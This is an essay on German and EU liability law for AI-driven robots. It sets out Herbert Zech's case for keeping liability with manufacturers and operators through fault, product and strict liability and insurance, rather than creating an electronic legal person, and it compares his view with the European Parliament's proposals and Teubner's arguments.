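# Herbert Zech's case against electronic legal personhood for AI systems

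## The electronic person and the problem it was meant to solve

An electronic person, or e-person, is a proposed legal status under which a robot or other AI system would itself owe compensation for harm it causes. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a non-binding resolution, brought the idea into European politics, and lawyers have argued about it ever since. Herbert Zech, a professor of private law and technology law in Berlin, would instead rely on the liability of the people and firms behind the machine.

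Suppose a courier company in a German city runs a delivery robot that adjusts its driving as it gathers experience. The robot cuts sharply around a parked bicycle, a manoeuvre that nobody programmed and that never occurred in testing, and knocks over a pedestrian, who breaks a hip. Treatment, lost wages and pain add up to €40,000. The manufacturer had tested the robot as thoroughly as engineers knew how, the courier company had serviced it and installed every update, and the pedestrian was just walking home. If the pedestrian has no claim against anyone, the pedestrian or their health insurer will have to bear the €40,000.

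### Who pays under existing rules

The pedestrian's lawyer would start with fault liability, the general rule for accidents in German law. Under section 823(1) of the German Civil Code, anyone who intentionally or negligently injures another person's body, health, property or similar rights must pay for the damage. The law scholar Christine Wendehorst, in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes fault as the justification for shifting a loss from the victim to the person who caused it. In practice, German courts ask which safety measures were possible and reasonable, as Zech explains in *Intelligente Agenten und das Recht* (2016). They weigh costs against benefits, and they demand more where people could be killed or injured. A courier company that had ignored a software update could well lose on this ground. The company in the example took every precaution that could be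 expected of it, so it owes nothing, provided that it was allowed to send the robot out.

That proviso matters because Zech thought in 2016 that anyone who used a truly self-learning robot was in principle breaching a duty, since nobody could yet estimate or control the risk. He made exceptions for robots that the user fenced in or watched continuously, and he accepted that a statute could permit more. On that view, the courier company was careless. But once a legislature permits such robots on the pavement, a careful operator has a good defence.

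Under product liability, the pedestrian can claim against the manufacturer without proving carelessness, but must prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if its design, a production error or poor instructions make it less safe than people are entitled to expect. The rules in force during the 2017 debate came from a 1985 EU directive, to which the EU adopted a successor in 2024. A cracked axle would be an easy case under the 1985 rules, but a driving habit that the robot picked up after the sale is much harder. Those rules assess the product as it was when it left the producer, and Wendehorst points out that connected products keep changing after that.

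The manufacturer may also have a defence for development risks, which are dangers that nobody could have discovered with the science and technology of the time. Zech doubted that this defence would help the maker of a learning robot, because people already know that such a machine may develop manoeuvres of its own, even if no one can foresee the particular one. He saw good reasons to treat that unpredictability as a design defect in itself. He also regards product liability as liability for breach of duty, even though it does not require fault, because a defect in effect means that the manufacturer fell short of a standard. If a court found that the maker of the delivery robot had met the standard, the pedestrian would again receive no compensation.

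Strict liability (in German, *Gefährdungshaftung*) requires neither carelessness nor a defect. A person who runs a risky activity pays if the risk materialises. Most Germans know this from cars. Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a car must compensate people whom its operation injures, up to a statutory maximum and with an exception for force majeure. Ruth Janal explains in the same 2016 volume that the keeper is the person who benefits from the car and can control its use as a source of danger. Compulsory insurance protects both the victim and the keeper's savings. If the brakes of a well-serviced car fail without warning, the keeper is still liable and the insurer pays.

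Christian Armbrüster, another contributor to the volume, argued that this remains true when software steers the car, because the victim does not care whether a human or a program made the mistake. So a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car is fairly well protected. But German courts impose strict liability only where a statute provides for it, and in 2016 Zech found no statute directed at the particular risks of robots. A few older statutes might happen to apply, for instance to drones as aircraft. If the delivery robot does not count as a motor vehicle, its victim has to rely on liability for fault or for a defective product.

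### The responsibility gap

Supporters of the electronic person feared that cases of this kind would multiply. They called the result a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and no person has to answer for it. The European Parliament set out the reasoning in the recitals, the numbered reasons that open its resolution. It argued that existing rules work where a robot's behaviour can be traced to a particular human who could have foreseen and avoided it. But as robots become more autonomous, they are less like simple tools of their makers and users, and robots that learn from experience are to some degree unpredictable. The Parliament concluded that the traditional rules would not be enough to identify who must pay.

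The technical part of this argument is sound, and Zech accepts it. In *Risiken digitaler Systeme*, Zech (2020) sums up the change as training instead of programming. In a conventional program, a human writes the rules that turn inputs into outputs. A learning system derives such rules from data, so the programmer has less control over its behaviour. This makes the behaviour harder to predict before an accident and can make it harder to explain afterwards. The pedestrian therefore has more difficulty showing that someone should have foreseen the accident, and may have more difficulty proving what went wrong.

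Networks can also make it hard to trace the cause of damage, a difficulty that has little to do with learning. Wendehorst gives the example of a smart watering system that floods a garden. The cause may lie in the system itself, in a humidity sensor the owner bought separately, or in weather data from another provider. Each supplier can blame the others, and the victim may never find out which one to sue.

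The legal theorist Gunther Teubner went furthest, arguing in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* (2019) that software agents need a legal status. When they decide autonomously, he wrote, human actors suffer a massive loss of control, and a law focused only on humans cannot fill the resulting gaps. He acknowledged that the prevailing view among German private lawyers was that the traditional instruments were entirely sufficient.

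The size of the gap depends on the kind of liability. Unpredictability is a serious obstacle to claims based on fault, and perhaps to those based on defect, but not to strict liability, which has never required foresight. The European Parliament noted in the recitals that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does, which is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that the traditional rules would fail. The pedestrian's problem, then, is that the German list of activities subject to strict liability may not include delivery robots, and a legislature could add them. Janal proposed extending strict liability to an accident very like Wendehorst's, in which an intelligent watering system floods the neighbour's land. Janal argued that the person who put the system to use should pay, whether the cause was a programming error, an unexpected step in learning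 or a hacker. Strict liability helps less when a victim cannot tell which of several connected machines did the damage, because the defendant must still have some causal link to the harm.

### Legal personality, with and without money

The electronic person would close the gap differently, by making the robot the defendant. Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. Human beings have it, and so do limited companies. A German private limited company, or GmbH, can own property, conclude contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. If the courier company is a GmbH and loses in court, the GmbH pays from its own bank account, and the shareholders normally don't have to use their own money. Lawmakers can also grant only part of this capacity, such as the capacity to conclude contracts on someone else's behalf. Lawyers call this partial legal capacity.

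A company does not need a mind to be a legal person. Legislatures created the status because it was useful for trade and investment, and in principle they could extend it to robots. Robots do not have it under present law, so nobody can sue them.

The company also illustrates that an artificial debtor is useful to a victim only if it can pay. Stefan Müller (2019), in *Kommt die E-Person?*, observed that private liability makes legal and economic sense only where there are assets to match the debt. If a court ordered the delivery robot to pay €40,000 and the robot owned nothing, the pedestrian could not collect the money. A human being or a firm would first have to provide the robot with capital or buy insurance for it.

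### What the European Parliament asked for in 2017

The resolution began in the Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs, where Mady Delvaux was rapporteur, the member in charge of the file. Her draft, Delvaux (2016), in *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, bears the date 31 May 2016, and the full Parliament adopted the final text on 16 February 2017. In paragraph 59 the European Parliament called on the European Commission to examine "all possible legal solutions" to the liability question and listed six examples. Five of them concern money and record-keeping:

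- compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot, on the model of cars
- a compensation fund that would do more than cover uninsured damage
- limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who pay into a fund or jointly take out insurance
- a choice between one general fund and a separate fund for each category of robot
- a public register in which anyone could look up a robot's fund and the limits of its liability

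In the sixth, paragraph 59(f), the Parliament asked the Commission to consider whether robots should "in the long run" receive a legal status of their own. The most sophisticated autonomous machines, if no others, could then have "the status of electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". It added that electronic personality might also apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties. This wording is broad enough to cover contracts as well as accidents.

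The Parliament did not say how sophisticated a robot had to be to qualify, but paragraph 1 listed the features of a "smart robot": autonomy through sensors or the exchange of data, the ability to adapt its behaviour to its surroundings, at least a minor physical support, and the absence of biological life. Learning from experience was optional. The delivery robot would meet this description, but a trading program with no body would not. It is unclear whether the delivery robot would also rank among the most sophisticated.

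An electronic person's obligation is clearer, at least on paper. It would have to pay compensation for any damage it caused. But paragraph 59(f) contains nothing on assets, so it is unclear where the money would come from. The other five options suggest an answer. A robot with its own registered fund, and with backers who could lose no more than they had contributed, would look much like a limited company. The Parliament did not make this connection explicit, and it would have had to reconcile it with paragraph 52, where it asked that, outside cases of property damage, no future law should restrict compensation merely because a non-human agent had caused the harm. An electronic person with only €25,000 could not pay the pedestrian's €40,000 unless an insurer or a further fund covered the difference.

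The resolution changed no one's legal position. In it, the Parliament used its power under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to ask the Commission to propose legislation, in this case a directive on civil law rules for robotics. The electronic person was a minor part of this request. In paragraph 59(f), the Parliament asked only for a study of the idea, which it placed in the distant future. The annex, which contains the Parliament's recommendations for the directive, includes compulsory insurance and a supplementary fund in its part on civil liability, but no electronic personality. In paragraph 56, the Parliament also stated that, at least for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human and not with a robot.

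### Herbert Zech

Zech has held the chair of civil law, technology and IT law at Humboldt University in Berlin since April 2019, and the post includes a directorship at the Weizenbaum Institute, a research institute for the networked society. According to his university *Curriculum Vitae*, he studied law in Erlangen and Munich, wrote his doctorate on company law, and practised tax and corporate law before going to Kaiserslautern in 2003 to study biology. From 2012 he taught at the University of Basel, where he wrote his 2016 chapter on civil liability for the use of robots, before the Parliament's vote. *Risiken digitaler Systeme* followed in January 2020. It is a longer version of the technical chapter in his main work on the subject, an expert report for the German Jurists' Conference (Deutscher Juristentag), an association whose congresses debate law reform. The question in the report's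 title is whether the decisions of autonomous digital systems call for new rules on responsibility and liability. The report takes up 112 pages in the collected reports by Zech, Steinmeyer and colleagues. It was published in 2020 and debated at the conference in Bonn in 2022.

In these texts Zech treats AI systems as tools and places liability on the people and firms that control the risks the systems create. An electronic person would therefore serve no purpose. This conclusion follows mainly from his theory of liability, because he has written only briefly about legal personality itself.

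## Why Zech keeps liability with people and firms

### Tools for the time being

Before lawyers can say who is liable for a digital system, they have to decide whether to treat it as a tool or as an actor. In his Bitburg lecture (2020), *Haftung für künstliche Intelligenz*, Zech calls this a basic choice and chooses to treat the system as a tool. He grants that these tools are becoming more complex and powerful, but he sees no need to give up this view, because lawyers can still assess and regulate the use of such a system as the use of a tool. The passage is only four sentences long. A footnote lists more than a dozen writings on legal personality for digital systems, including Teubner's, but Zech does not discuss any of them in the text.

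Zech writes that digital systems should "still" count as tools, which ties his view to the technology of the time. He does not rule out that a machine could one day be an actor. In 2016 he wrote that it was unclear whether and when autonomous systems would become self-aware, and whether the law might then have to grant them personality. He considered this a question for legal philosophy.

The same chapter closes with a short section on whether robots themselves should be liable. Zech separates two ideas that are easy to confuse under the name "electronic person". The first is that robots might some day develop a personality of their own, and that the law might then recognise them as natural persons, as it does human beings. Zech remarks that the law has not taken this step even for self-aware animals.

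The other idea is a new kind of company that pays for the damage a robot causes. The company would be separate from the robot, which could act for it only as a firm's computer already does when it sends out orders and acceptances in the firm's name. German law requires every company to have an organ that represents it, such as the managing director of a GmbH, and this must be someone with the capacity to enter into contracts, usually a human being. The law also requires public disclosure and, to a limited extent, capital. Zech adds the practical objection that robots are supposed to help large numbers of people in everyday life, and a private household could hardly set up a company for each robot.

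These objections are not conclusive. The rules on organs and capital come from existing company law, and a legislature that created an electronic person could write different rules for it. The legislature could also spare households the paperwork, for instance by requiring the manufacturer to register each robot before the sale.

Zech notes that if a robot were a legal person, its user would have caused an injury only indirectly. The user could still be liable, because section 831 of the German Civil Code would readily apply. That section makes an employer liable for harm done by a helper unless the employer can show that they took proper care. A careful user would probably escape liability, as Zech expects for any autonomous robot that the law has permitted, and the victim could then recover only from whatever the robot owned.

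### What Zech means by autonomy

The case for the electronic person depends heavily on the claim that robots act autonomously. Zech defines autonomy as independence from instructions that people have given in advance. Literally, autonomy means making one's own rules, which in a digital system are the rules by which it processes information. The programmer of a learning system sets only some of these rules, and the trainer, who selects the data from which the system learns, also influences them. Strictly speaking, autonomy is only what remains after the influence of both is accounted for, which for Zech amounts to the spontaneous effects that can appear in complex learning systems. He thinks this distinction matters little for liability, so he equates autonomy with the ability to learn.

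Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees. Zech suggests that a navigation system is already autonomous to some extent when it changes the route in response to a traffic jam, although its method of calculating routes stays the same. The delivery robot is more autonomous. It is hard to say at what point on this scale a system should itself become liable. The law could still set a threshold, just as it makes people adults on a particular birthday although they mature gradually. But anyone proposing a threshold has to justify where it falls, and a greater ability to learn is not obviously a reason to make a system liable for damages.

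Zech also insists that he uses "autonomy" in a technical sense, which differs from its meanings in philosophy and law. The European Parliament's resolution similarly described the autonomy of robots as purely technological. Zech is more concerned about the term "artificial intelligence", because it can lead people to equate digital systems with natural or even human intelligence without examining the comparison. He cites the American law professor Jack Balkin, who calls the habit of imagining a little person inside the machine the "homunculus fallacy".

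Zech turned this warning into a point of legal method in his contribution to *Digitale Disruption und Recht* (2020), edited by Eifert. Courts often fill a gap in the law by analogy, applying a rule made for one situation to a similar one. According to Zech, they may do so only after comparing the interests of everyone affected, and a first impression of similarity is not enough. For example, the rules on owning physical things do not fit data, even though people call it the new oil, because any number of firms can use the same data at once.

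Comparing a robot to a human assistant also fails if the comparison considers only intelligence. A lawyer also has to ask whether outsiders can recognise the helper as such, how much control the user keeps and whether the people affected can avoid it. Above all, an employee can own property from which to pay damages, while a machine has none. Zech allows the analogy, but he thinks lawyers should first try rules that treat the system as a tool, and turn to the rules on human helpers only if the tool rules do not lead to a sensible result. Zech does not say so, but this implies that supporters of the electronic person would first have to show that liability for tools has failed.

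### Liability as a way of steering risk

Zech sees liability mainly as an instrument for steering risk. In the Bitburg lecture, he explains that the aim is the level of risk that brings society the greatest economic benefit, not the prevention of harm at any price. People who have to pay for the accidents they cause will take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it prevents. Under strict liability, they will also consider whether the activity is worth its risks, since they pay even when they have been careful. Zech values this because it gives developers and users, who generally know more about a new technology than legislators and judges do, a reason to use that knowledge and acquire more.

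In *Liability for AI* (2021), Zech writes that liability rules fail if the liable person cannot influence the risk, or if nobody can determine who can. His test for who should be liable is therefore control of the risk, which consists of causing the risk, knowing about it and being able to change the behaviour that creates it, either by taking more care or by doing the risky activity less.

Zech does not apply this test to an electronic person in the article, so the application here is this report's own. A robot can cause an accident, may store a good deal of information about its surroundings and, if it learns, can change its behaviour. But a judgment ordering it to pay €40,000 would not change how it drives unless someone had designed it to protect its money. An engineer could do that, for example by counting every euro of damages as a penalty during training. The engineer would then decide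 how heavy the penalty should be and which accidents it should cover, and the law would still need to give the engineer, or the engineer's employer, a reason to get this right.

Zech acknowledges that strict liability with compulsory insurance can also spread losses evenly over a large group, even if its members do not fully control the risk. He thinks German car keepers' liability mainly does this and does little to reduce accidents. So the argument from incentives does not by itself rule out an electronic person designed simply as a fund to compensate victims. Rejecting that design also requires asking who would pay into the fund.

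### Where the control goes

Zech describes much of the shift to automated systems as a transfer of control from some people to others, whereas Teubner and other supporters of a new legal status say that humans are losing control of machines. The driver of an ordinary car decides when to brake. In an automated car, the manufacturer's programmers have largely made that decision in advance, and the driver has become a passenger. A private user of such a system has hardly any influence beyond deciding to use it, and Zech expects even that decision to become difficult in a world full of digital systems.

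Once a system learns, some of the programmer's control passes to the trainer. How much the trainer gains depends on the method, as Zech shows with pictures of cats and dogs:

- In supervised learning, the trainer labels the pictures, so the system learns a distinction that the trainer already knows.
- In reinforcement learning, the pictures have no labels, but the trainer tells the system after each attempt whether it was right.
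- In unsupervised learning, the system looks for patterns that the trainer does not know either, which leaves the trainer with the least control.

Even in the last case, someone chooses the data, and a poor choice can have serious consequences. Zech mentions image-recognition systems that accidentally learned to read the captions instead of the pictures. Someone can also end the learning phase and freeze the system, if the designers have allowed for this.

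The trainer may be the manufacturer, the firm that runs the machine or a separate company. If the maker of the delivery robot trains it and stops its learning before selling it, the courier company can choose the routes and maintain the brakes but has no influence on how the robot learned to pass a parked bicycle. If the courier company lets the robot keep learning on its daily rounds, the company becomes a trainer too. Zech concludes that such an operator controls more of the risk than the operator of a conventional system. He also distinguishes firms whose main business is running digital systems from users without special knowledge, because he thinks better technical knowledge means stronger control.

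Zech says that autonomy reduces people's ability to control a system, especially one that finds its own solutions or even sets its own goals, so the total amount of human control does not always stay the same. Perhaps nobody could have prevented the delivery robot's sudden turn around the bicycle by correcting a particular line of code or piece of data. If so, the manufacturer may seem no better a target for incentives than the robot.

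Economists have objected that liability cannot influence what firms do about dangers they cannot recognise, as with development risks. Zech answers that such ignorance is a matter of degree. The maker of a novel machine may not know what will go wrong, but it can know that something new might, and it can decide whether to take the chance. Even without foreseeing the accident with the bicycle, the maker of the delivery robot could test it for another six months, restrict it to quiet streets, lower its top speed or switch off learning after the sale. This is a good answer as long as some person or firm makes such choices and others can identify who made them. Identifying them is harder when many machines exchange data, and for this problem Zech considers insurance instead of liability.

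### A robot with €5,000

The following example, which does not come from Zech, uses figures to illustrate the question of who would fund compensation. A robot mower has a 1% chance each year of injuring someone, and the injury would cost €20,000. For €40 a year, its producer could add a safety measure that halves the chance to 0.5%. The expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the loss, would fall from €200 to €100 a year. A producer that has to pay for every injury in full would buy the measure, because spending €40 would save it an expected €100 a year.

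If the mower is an electronic person and it alone is liable, the people who funded it with €5,000 can lose no more than that. Their expected loss is 1% of €5,000, or €50 a year, and the safety measure would reduce it to €25. They won't spend €40 to save €25, so the mower remains twice as dangerous as it would be with the measure. When it injures someone, the victim collects €5,000 and is left €15,000 short. The measure would pay for itself only if the mower had more than €8,000, and a victim who collected €8,000 would still be €12,000 short.

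Real producers have other reasons to be careful, such as safety regulations and their reputation, and some would add the measure anyway. But liability would no longer give them a reason to add it.

In the Bitburg lecture, Zech discusses this problem in ordinary companies. He warns that strict liability loses its effect if the users of a risky technology operate through companies with too little capital, a practice he calls a looting strategy. He names two remedies. The law can require liability insurance, as it does for cars. He thinks this suits small risks that materialise often. Or the law can require firms to prove that they have funds or other cover, as German law does for certain environmental risks and for genetic engineering. Zech does not mention electronic persons here, but the mower with €5,000 has the same defect as an undercapitalised company.

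A supporter of the electronic person can reply that if the law accepts companies with limited assets and deals with the danger through insurance, it could do the same for robots. This is the best reply available, and it works in the example. If every mower had to be insured for the full €20,000, the premium would be €200 a year without the safety measure and €100 with it, leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit. The people who fund the mower would again spend €40 to save €100, and the victim would receive the whole sum. The insurer does have to check for the measure and lower the premium accordingly, because at a flat rate nobody would gain by buying it. Zech made a similar point in 2016, writing that compulsory insurance need not destroy the incentive to avoid accidents if the level of the premium preserves it.

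But the premium, like the mower's capital, would have to come from the producer or the owner, or from customers through a higher price. Even a robot that earned fees and paid its own premium would be using money its owner could otherwise have kept. A legislature could reach the same result by treating the producer or the operator like the keeper of a car, with strict liability, compulsory insurance and a cap on liability.

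The law could provide the one remaining possible advantage of electronic personhood, a single, obvious defendant for the victim, without creating a new legal person. The public register on the Parliament's list could name each robot's insurer, and with a right to claim directly from that insurer, the victim would not need to find out which of the people behind the machine to sue.

If the electronic person were liable instead of the producer and the operator, the victim would lose the defendants most likely to have money. If it were liable alongside them, it would provide an additional fund, but the courts would still have to decide when the producer and the operator must pay. The Parliament did not say in paragraph 59(f) which arrangement it intended.

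## The liability rules Zech proposes instead

At the end of the Bitburg lecture, Zech makes three recommendations, which he calls rough, for compensating victims without creating a new legal person. In the short term, courts can adjust duties of care and the burden of proof, and use product liability. In the medium term, legislators should consider strict liability for certain clearly defined digital systems. In the long term, if people can no longer avoid such systems in daily life, he thinks legislators should discuss replacing liability with accident insurance.

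His expert report for the Juristentag is more definite about strict liability. According to a detailed summary in *Haftungsfragen der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, by a working group of the German state justice ministries (Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“, 2023), Zech wants strict liability for systems that directly control hardware and either learn or exchange data with other systems. This would cover the delivery robot but not a chatbot that gives bad advice. In *Liability for AI*, Zech says this liability should fall primarily on producers. Operators could also be liable if running digital systems is their main business, but consumers should not be.

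### Why fault liability falls short

Under fault liability, a court has to decide how much care was enough. That is difficult for judges, who usually know less about a new technology than its developers do. They also rule after the accident, so they may overestimate how obvious the danger was beforehand. Firms therefore find it hard to predict what a court will demand.

Even a well-informed court can only enforce care. In an invented example, each delivery by robot saves a courier company 20 cents compared with a bicycle courier. Despite every reasonable precaution, the robots cause accidents that cost an average of 30 cents per delivery on busy streets and 5 cents on quiet ones. Under fault liability, the careful company pays for none of these accidents, so it sends robots everywhere. Each robot delivery on a busy street then costs society 10 cents more than it saves. Under strict liability,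 the company would lose those 10 cents itself. Even if no judge or official knew these figures, it would therefore keep the robots on quiet streets, where it still gains 15 cents per delivery, and use bicycles elsewhere.

Fault liability also gives potential victims a reason to protect themselves, because they bear any loss for which nobody is to blame. Zech thinks this incentive fails with new technology because pedestrians, for example, don't know how a learning robot behaves and can't avoid robots that are everywhere. Fault liability then promotes the technology while victims bear the losses, as Zech believes it did in early industrialisation. He finds this unacceptable today, partly because it is unfair and may turn the public against the technology.

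Judges could respond by setting a standard of care that hardly any firm could meet. This would come close to strict liability, but Zech objects that the courts would be making a decision that belongs to the legislature. Firms would also face years of uncertainty until the case law settled. However strict the courts became, fault liability would never cover development risks. Strict liability covers them and gives the firm a reason to make the technology safer before using it. An operator that cannot redesign a robot can pass some of this pressure on to the manufacturer through their contract.

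Zech thinks the most important argument against strict liability is that it may deter firms from pursuing useful inventions by making them pay for every accident. He replies that strict liability lets the firm judge whether the benefit is worth the risk, whereas a regulator who knows too little about a technology might have to ban it. He accepts that vague rules would deter firms unnecessarily. He therefore thinks a statute should define exactly which systems it covers and cap damages so that firms can calculate and insure the risk.

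But the cap weakens his own argument about incentives, because it works like the €5,000 limit in the mower example. A cap of several million euros would rarely matter for delivery robots, but a low cap would defeat the purpose of strict liability.

### An accident caused by someone else's data

Networks are the hardest case for Zech's approach, and he gives faulty data from other vehicles as an example. Suppose the courier company's robot relies partly on reports from nearby robots. One belongs to a parcel firm that has ignored a warning about a faulty sensor for weeks. The sensor misses a cyclist, so the parcel firm's robot reports that a side street is empty. A shared platform combines this report with a dozen others and sends the result to the courier company's robot, which turns into the street and hits the cyclist. The injury costs €40,000. The courier company and its robot's manufacturer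 have taken all the care a court could expect.

In Zech's first stage, the cyclist has to rely on fault or a defect. Courts could require firms to choose training data carefully and to monitor their robots in use. They could also reverse the burden of proof. Zech suggests borrowing from the rules under which people who employ helpers, supervise children or own buildings that collapse must show that they were careful. A court would then presume that a breach of duty by the manufacturer or operator caused the injury.

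This does not help the cyclist much, because the manufacturer and the courier company can prove that they took care. The parcel firm cannot, but the cyclist would first have to find out that its data played a part. Product liability under the 1985 rules has a similar problem, because the error may have come from data the robot received after the sale. The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ reports Zech's fear that the people responsible could disappear among the many participants.

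Strict liability, the second stage, would compensate the cyclist, because the cyclist knows which robot was involved and its manufacturer would be liable even without a defect. The courier company would also be liable if running robots counts as its main business, which it might for a firm with a large fleet but would not for a bakery with a single robot.

But the parcel firm, the only one that was careless, pays nothing unless someone can trace the false report back to it. Zech warns that strict liability for the visible operator can lead more distant contributors to take less care. In *Liability for AI*, he adds that the visible operator's insurance may become too expensive. His theory requires liability to follow control of the risk, but here the courier company pays because its robot was at the scene, even though the parcel firm could have prevented the accident by replacing a sensor.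 Making the robots liable would not solve this problem, because the parcel firm's robot would be just as hard to identify as its owner.

Zech writes that people can always identify the robot that directly caused physical damage, although he also expects cases where they cannot attribute the damage to anyone. If the robot is known, strict liability already secures compensation, so the argument for going beyond strict liability rests mainly on incentives.

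### Insurance in place of liability

In the third stage, insurance would compensate the cyclist without the need for a defendant. Zech models this on Germany's statutory insurance for accidents at work, which pays injured employees directly. The cyclist would only have to show that a digital system of a type covered by the insurance was an essential condition of the injury. The insurance would then pay the €40,000, and the firms that contribute to it would no longer be liable to victims. Teubner's risk pools also address the same difficulty.

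Everyone would be insured, but Zech suggests that only manufacturers and professional operators should contribute, because they know enough to influence the risk. A public body with regulatory powers would run the scheme and would also collect and publish information about accidents.

If the insurance pays for every accident, firms may do less to prevent them. Zech's first reply is recourse, where the insurer could reclaim the money from a firm whose breach of duty caused the accident. He cites section 110 of Book VII of the German Social Code, which allows this only for intent or gross negligence. Ignoring a warning for weeks might well qualify. Zech admits that the insurer would again have to prove who caused the accident, but he expects it to face technology firms on more equal terms than an injured cyclist could. Even an expert insurer will fail to prove this if the platform has kept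 no record of the separate reports, so duties to keep logs, which Zech mentions as a supplement to liability, would be essential.

He also proposes that firms pay higher contributions for riskier classes of system, with a surcharge for certain kinds of misconduct. The surcharge is a better answer than recourse because the insurer can impose it without proving what caused an accident. If an inspector found the parcel firm's faulty sensor, the insurer could raise the firm's contribution before anyone was hurt. But the insurer would need to inspect many machines and know which faults matter. Zech prefers strict liability to regulation because public bodies tend to lack such knowledge, so his scheme depends on the insurer building it up over time, as he expects it would.

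### The European Parliament's draft of 2020

In October 2020, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a regulation on liability for AI systems and supplied a draft. Operators would be strictly liable for harm caused by high-risk systems, and courts would presume operators were at fault when other AI systems caused harm. If a system had several operators, they would be jointly liable.

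Zech's main criticism of the draft concerns manufacturers. The draft distinguishes frontend operators, who have some control over a system's operation and benefit from it, from backend operators, who continuously define its features and provide data and support. A manufacturer that keeps updating its robots seems to be a backend operator. But the draft includes backend operators only if the Product Liability Directive does not already cover their liability. Zech sees two ways to read this exception. If it applies to anyone within the directive's general scope, manufacturers may fall outside the regulation altogether. If it applies only when the directive covers the particular damage, a manufacturer whose robot hurts someone without being defective could still be strictly liable.

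Zech makes the same criticism in *The European Parliament proposal for a regulation on liability*, where he finds that the draft does not conclusively settle manufacturers' responsibility. He would prefer to supplement the product liability rules with strict liability for producers of clearly defined high-risk systems.

Under the draft, a private owner could also be a frontend operator, whereas Zech would exempt consumers because they lack control. Private car keepers in Germany are already strictly liable and must be insured, but Zech doubts that this model would work as easily for digital systems, because there may be so many of them.

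### The vote in Bonn and the ministries' objection

The Juristentag followed Zech on several points in September 2022. According to the law journal Betriebs-Berater (2022), participants recommended that courts presume a defect once an autonomous digital system has caused damage. If the defect is established, courts should also presume that it caused the injury. The manufacturer could rebut both presumptions. Participants also wanted the EU to clarify that product liability applies to software and to extend it to development risks for digital products. Gerhard Wagner, who chaired the civil law section, called the results astonishingly progressive by the Juristentag's standards.

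According to the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“, participants also voted for strict liability of manufacturers even without a defect, and for presumed fault of operators of all digital systems. They wanted operators to be strictly liable if their systems are about as dangerous as motor vehicles or aircraft. Unlike Zech, they wanted this strict liability to apply to consumers as well as businesses. All the liability rules reported by the journal and the working group apply to manufacturers or operators. Neither mentions a vote on legal personality, though both report only a selection of the resolutions.

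The working group saw no need for new strict liability. It argued that German law reserves strict liability for special dangers, where harm is particularly likely or serious. In its view, the opacity of AI systems, their ability to learn and their connections with other systems mainly make it harder to find out what caused an accident, rather than making the systems more dangerous, and the right remedy is to change the rules of evidence.

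This argument is somewhat convincing in the cyclist's case, where the false report is hard to trace. It is less convincing for learning systems, because a robot that learns to make a sharp turn on its own may hit a pedestrian whom a conventional robot would have missed. Easier proof would not help that pedestrian if everyone involved had been careful and the robot was not defective. The Juristentag's comparison with motor vehicles and aircraft partly addresses the ministries' concern, since it excludes harmless machines. The delivery robot would be a borderline case, because it can break a hip but is slower and lighter than a car.

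### The law in December 2026

The Commission did not adopt the Parliament's plan for strict operator liability. On 28 September 2022, five days after the Juristentag ended, it proposed two directives. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, would have kept fault as the basis of liability but made it easier to prove, through disclosure of evidence and rebuttable presumptions. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw this proposal because it expected no agreement, and withdrew it later that year. National law therefore still mainly governs fault liability for AI.

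The other proposal became the new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, which has been in force since 8 December 2024, according to BVMed's *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Member states must transpose it by 9 December 2026. The directive treats software and AI systems as products and sets no upper limit on liability, according to *Product liability extended* by the German chamber organisation DIHK. Zech, by contrast, favours caps for strict liability. Under the directive, once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. A defendant who refuses faces presumptions in the claimant's favour.

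The Bundestag adopted the German implementing act in the second week of October 2026, according to a press release by the governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The new rules apply from 9 December, as Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. The government's bill limited them to products placed on the market from that date, as the consultancy PwC Deutschland noted in *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software* (2026). If the act kept that limit, someone harmed by an older robot would still have to rely on the old law.

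The reform legislates part of what Zech expected the courts to do in the short term. A pedestrian hit by a new delivery robot will find it easier to obtain the manufacturer's test records. Article 7 of the directive also requires judges to consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold, so they may well treat the robot's sudden turn around the bicycle as a defect. But manufacturers can still invoke development risks under Article 11 unless a member state restricts this defence, and they owe nothing under the directive if the product is not defective. The pedestrian would then need the strict liability or accident insurance that Zech proposes, neither of which the directive provides.

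## Where Zech stands in the German and European debate

### Teubner's case for treating software as an actor

Teubner, in *Digital Personhood?*, offers the most developed alternative to Zech's view of AI systems as tools. He thinks that some software already makes its own decisions, and that lawyers distort the facts when they treat those decisions as human. Suppose a wholesaler lets a program negotiate with suppliers, and it orders 40 tonnes of coffee at a price that nobody at the firm chose or expected. Forster and Rieder explain in *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte* (2021) that a contract under German law requires declarations of intent, and that such a program fits none of the usual categories. It is not a messenger, because no human wrote the message. If it counts as a representative and exceeds its authority, section 179 of the Civil Code would make it liable to the supplier, but it has no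 money.

Most German lawyers attribute such an order to the wholesaler, though for different reasons, as Wendehorst notes in *Ist der Roboter haftbar?* (Forschung & Lehre, 2020). Teubner thinks this hides what has happened. He writes, in a passage Auer quotes in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten* (2019), that anyone who considers it unconstitutional to delegate decisions to algorithms should ban the practice rather than quietly permit it and then pretend that no delegation took place.

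Teubner sees a similar problem with liability. Under section 278 of the German Civil Code, a firm is liable for the mistakes of the employees it uses to perform a contract, however carefully it chose them. If software makes the same mistake and the firm was careful, the customer bears the loss under the prevailing view. Teubner considers this gap hardly tolerable. He distinguishes three situations and proposes a different legal status for each.

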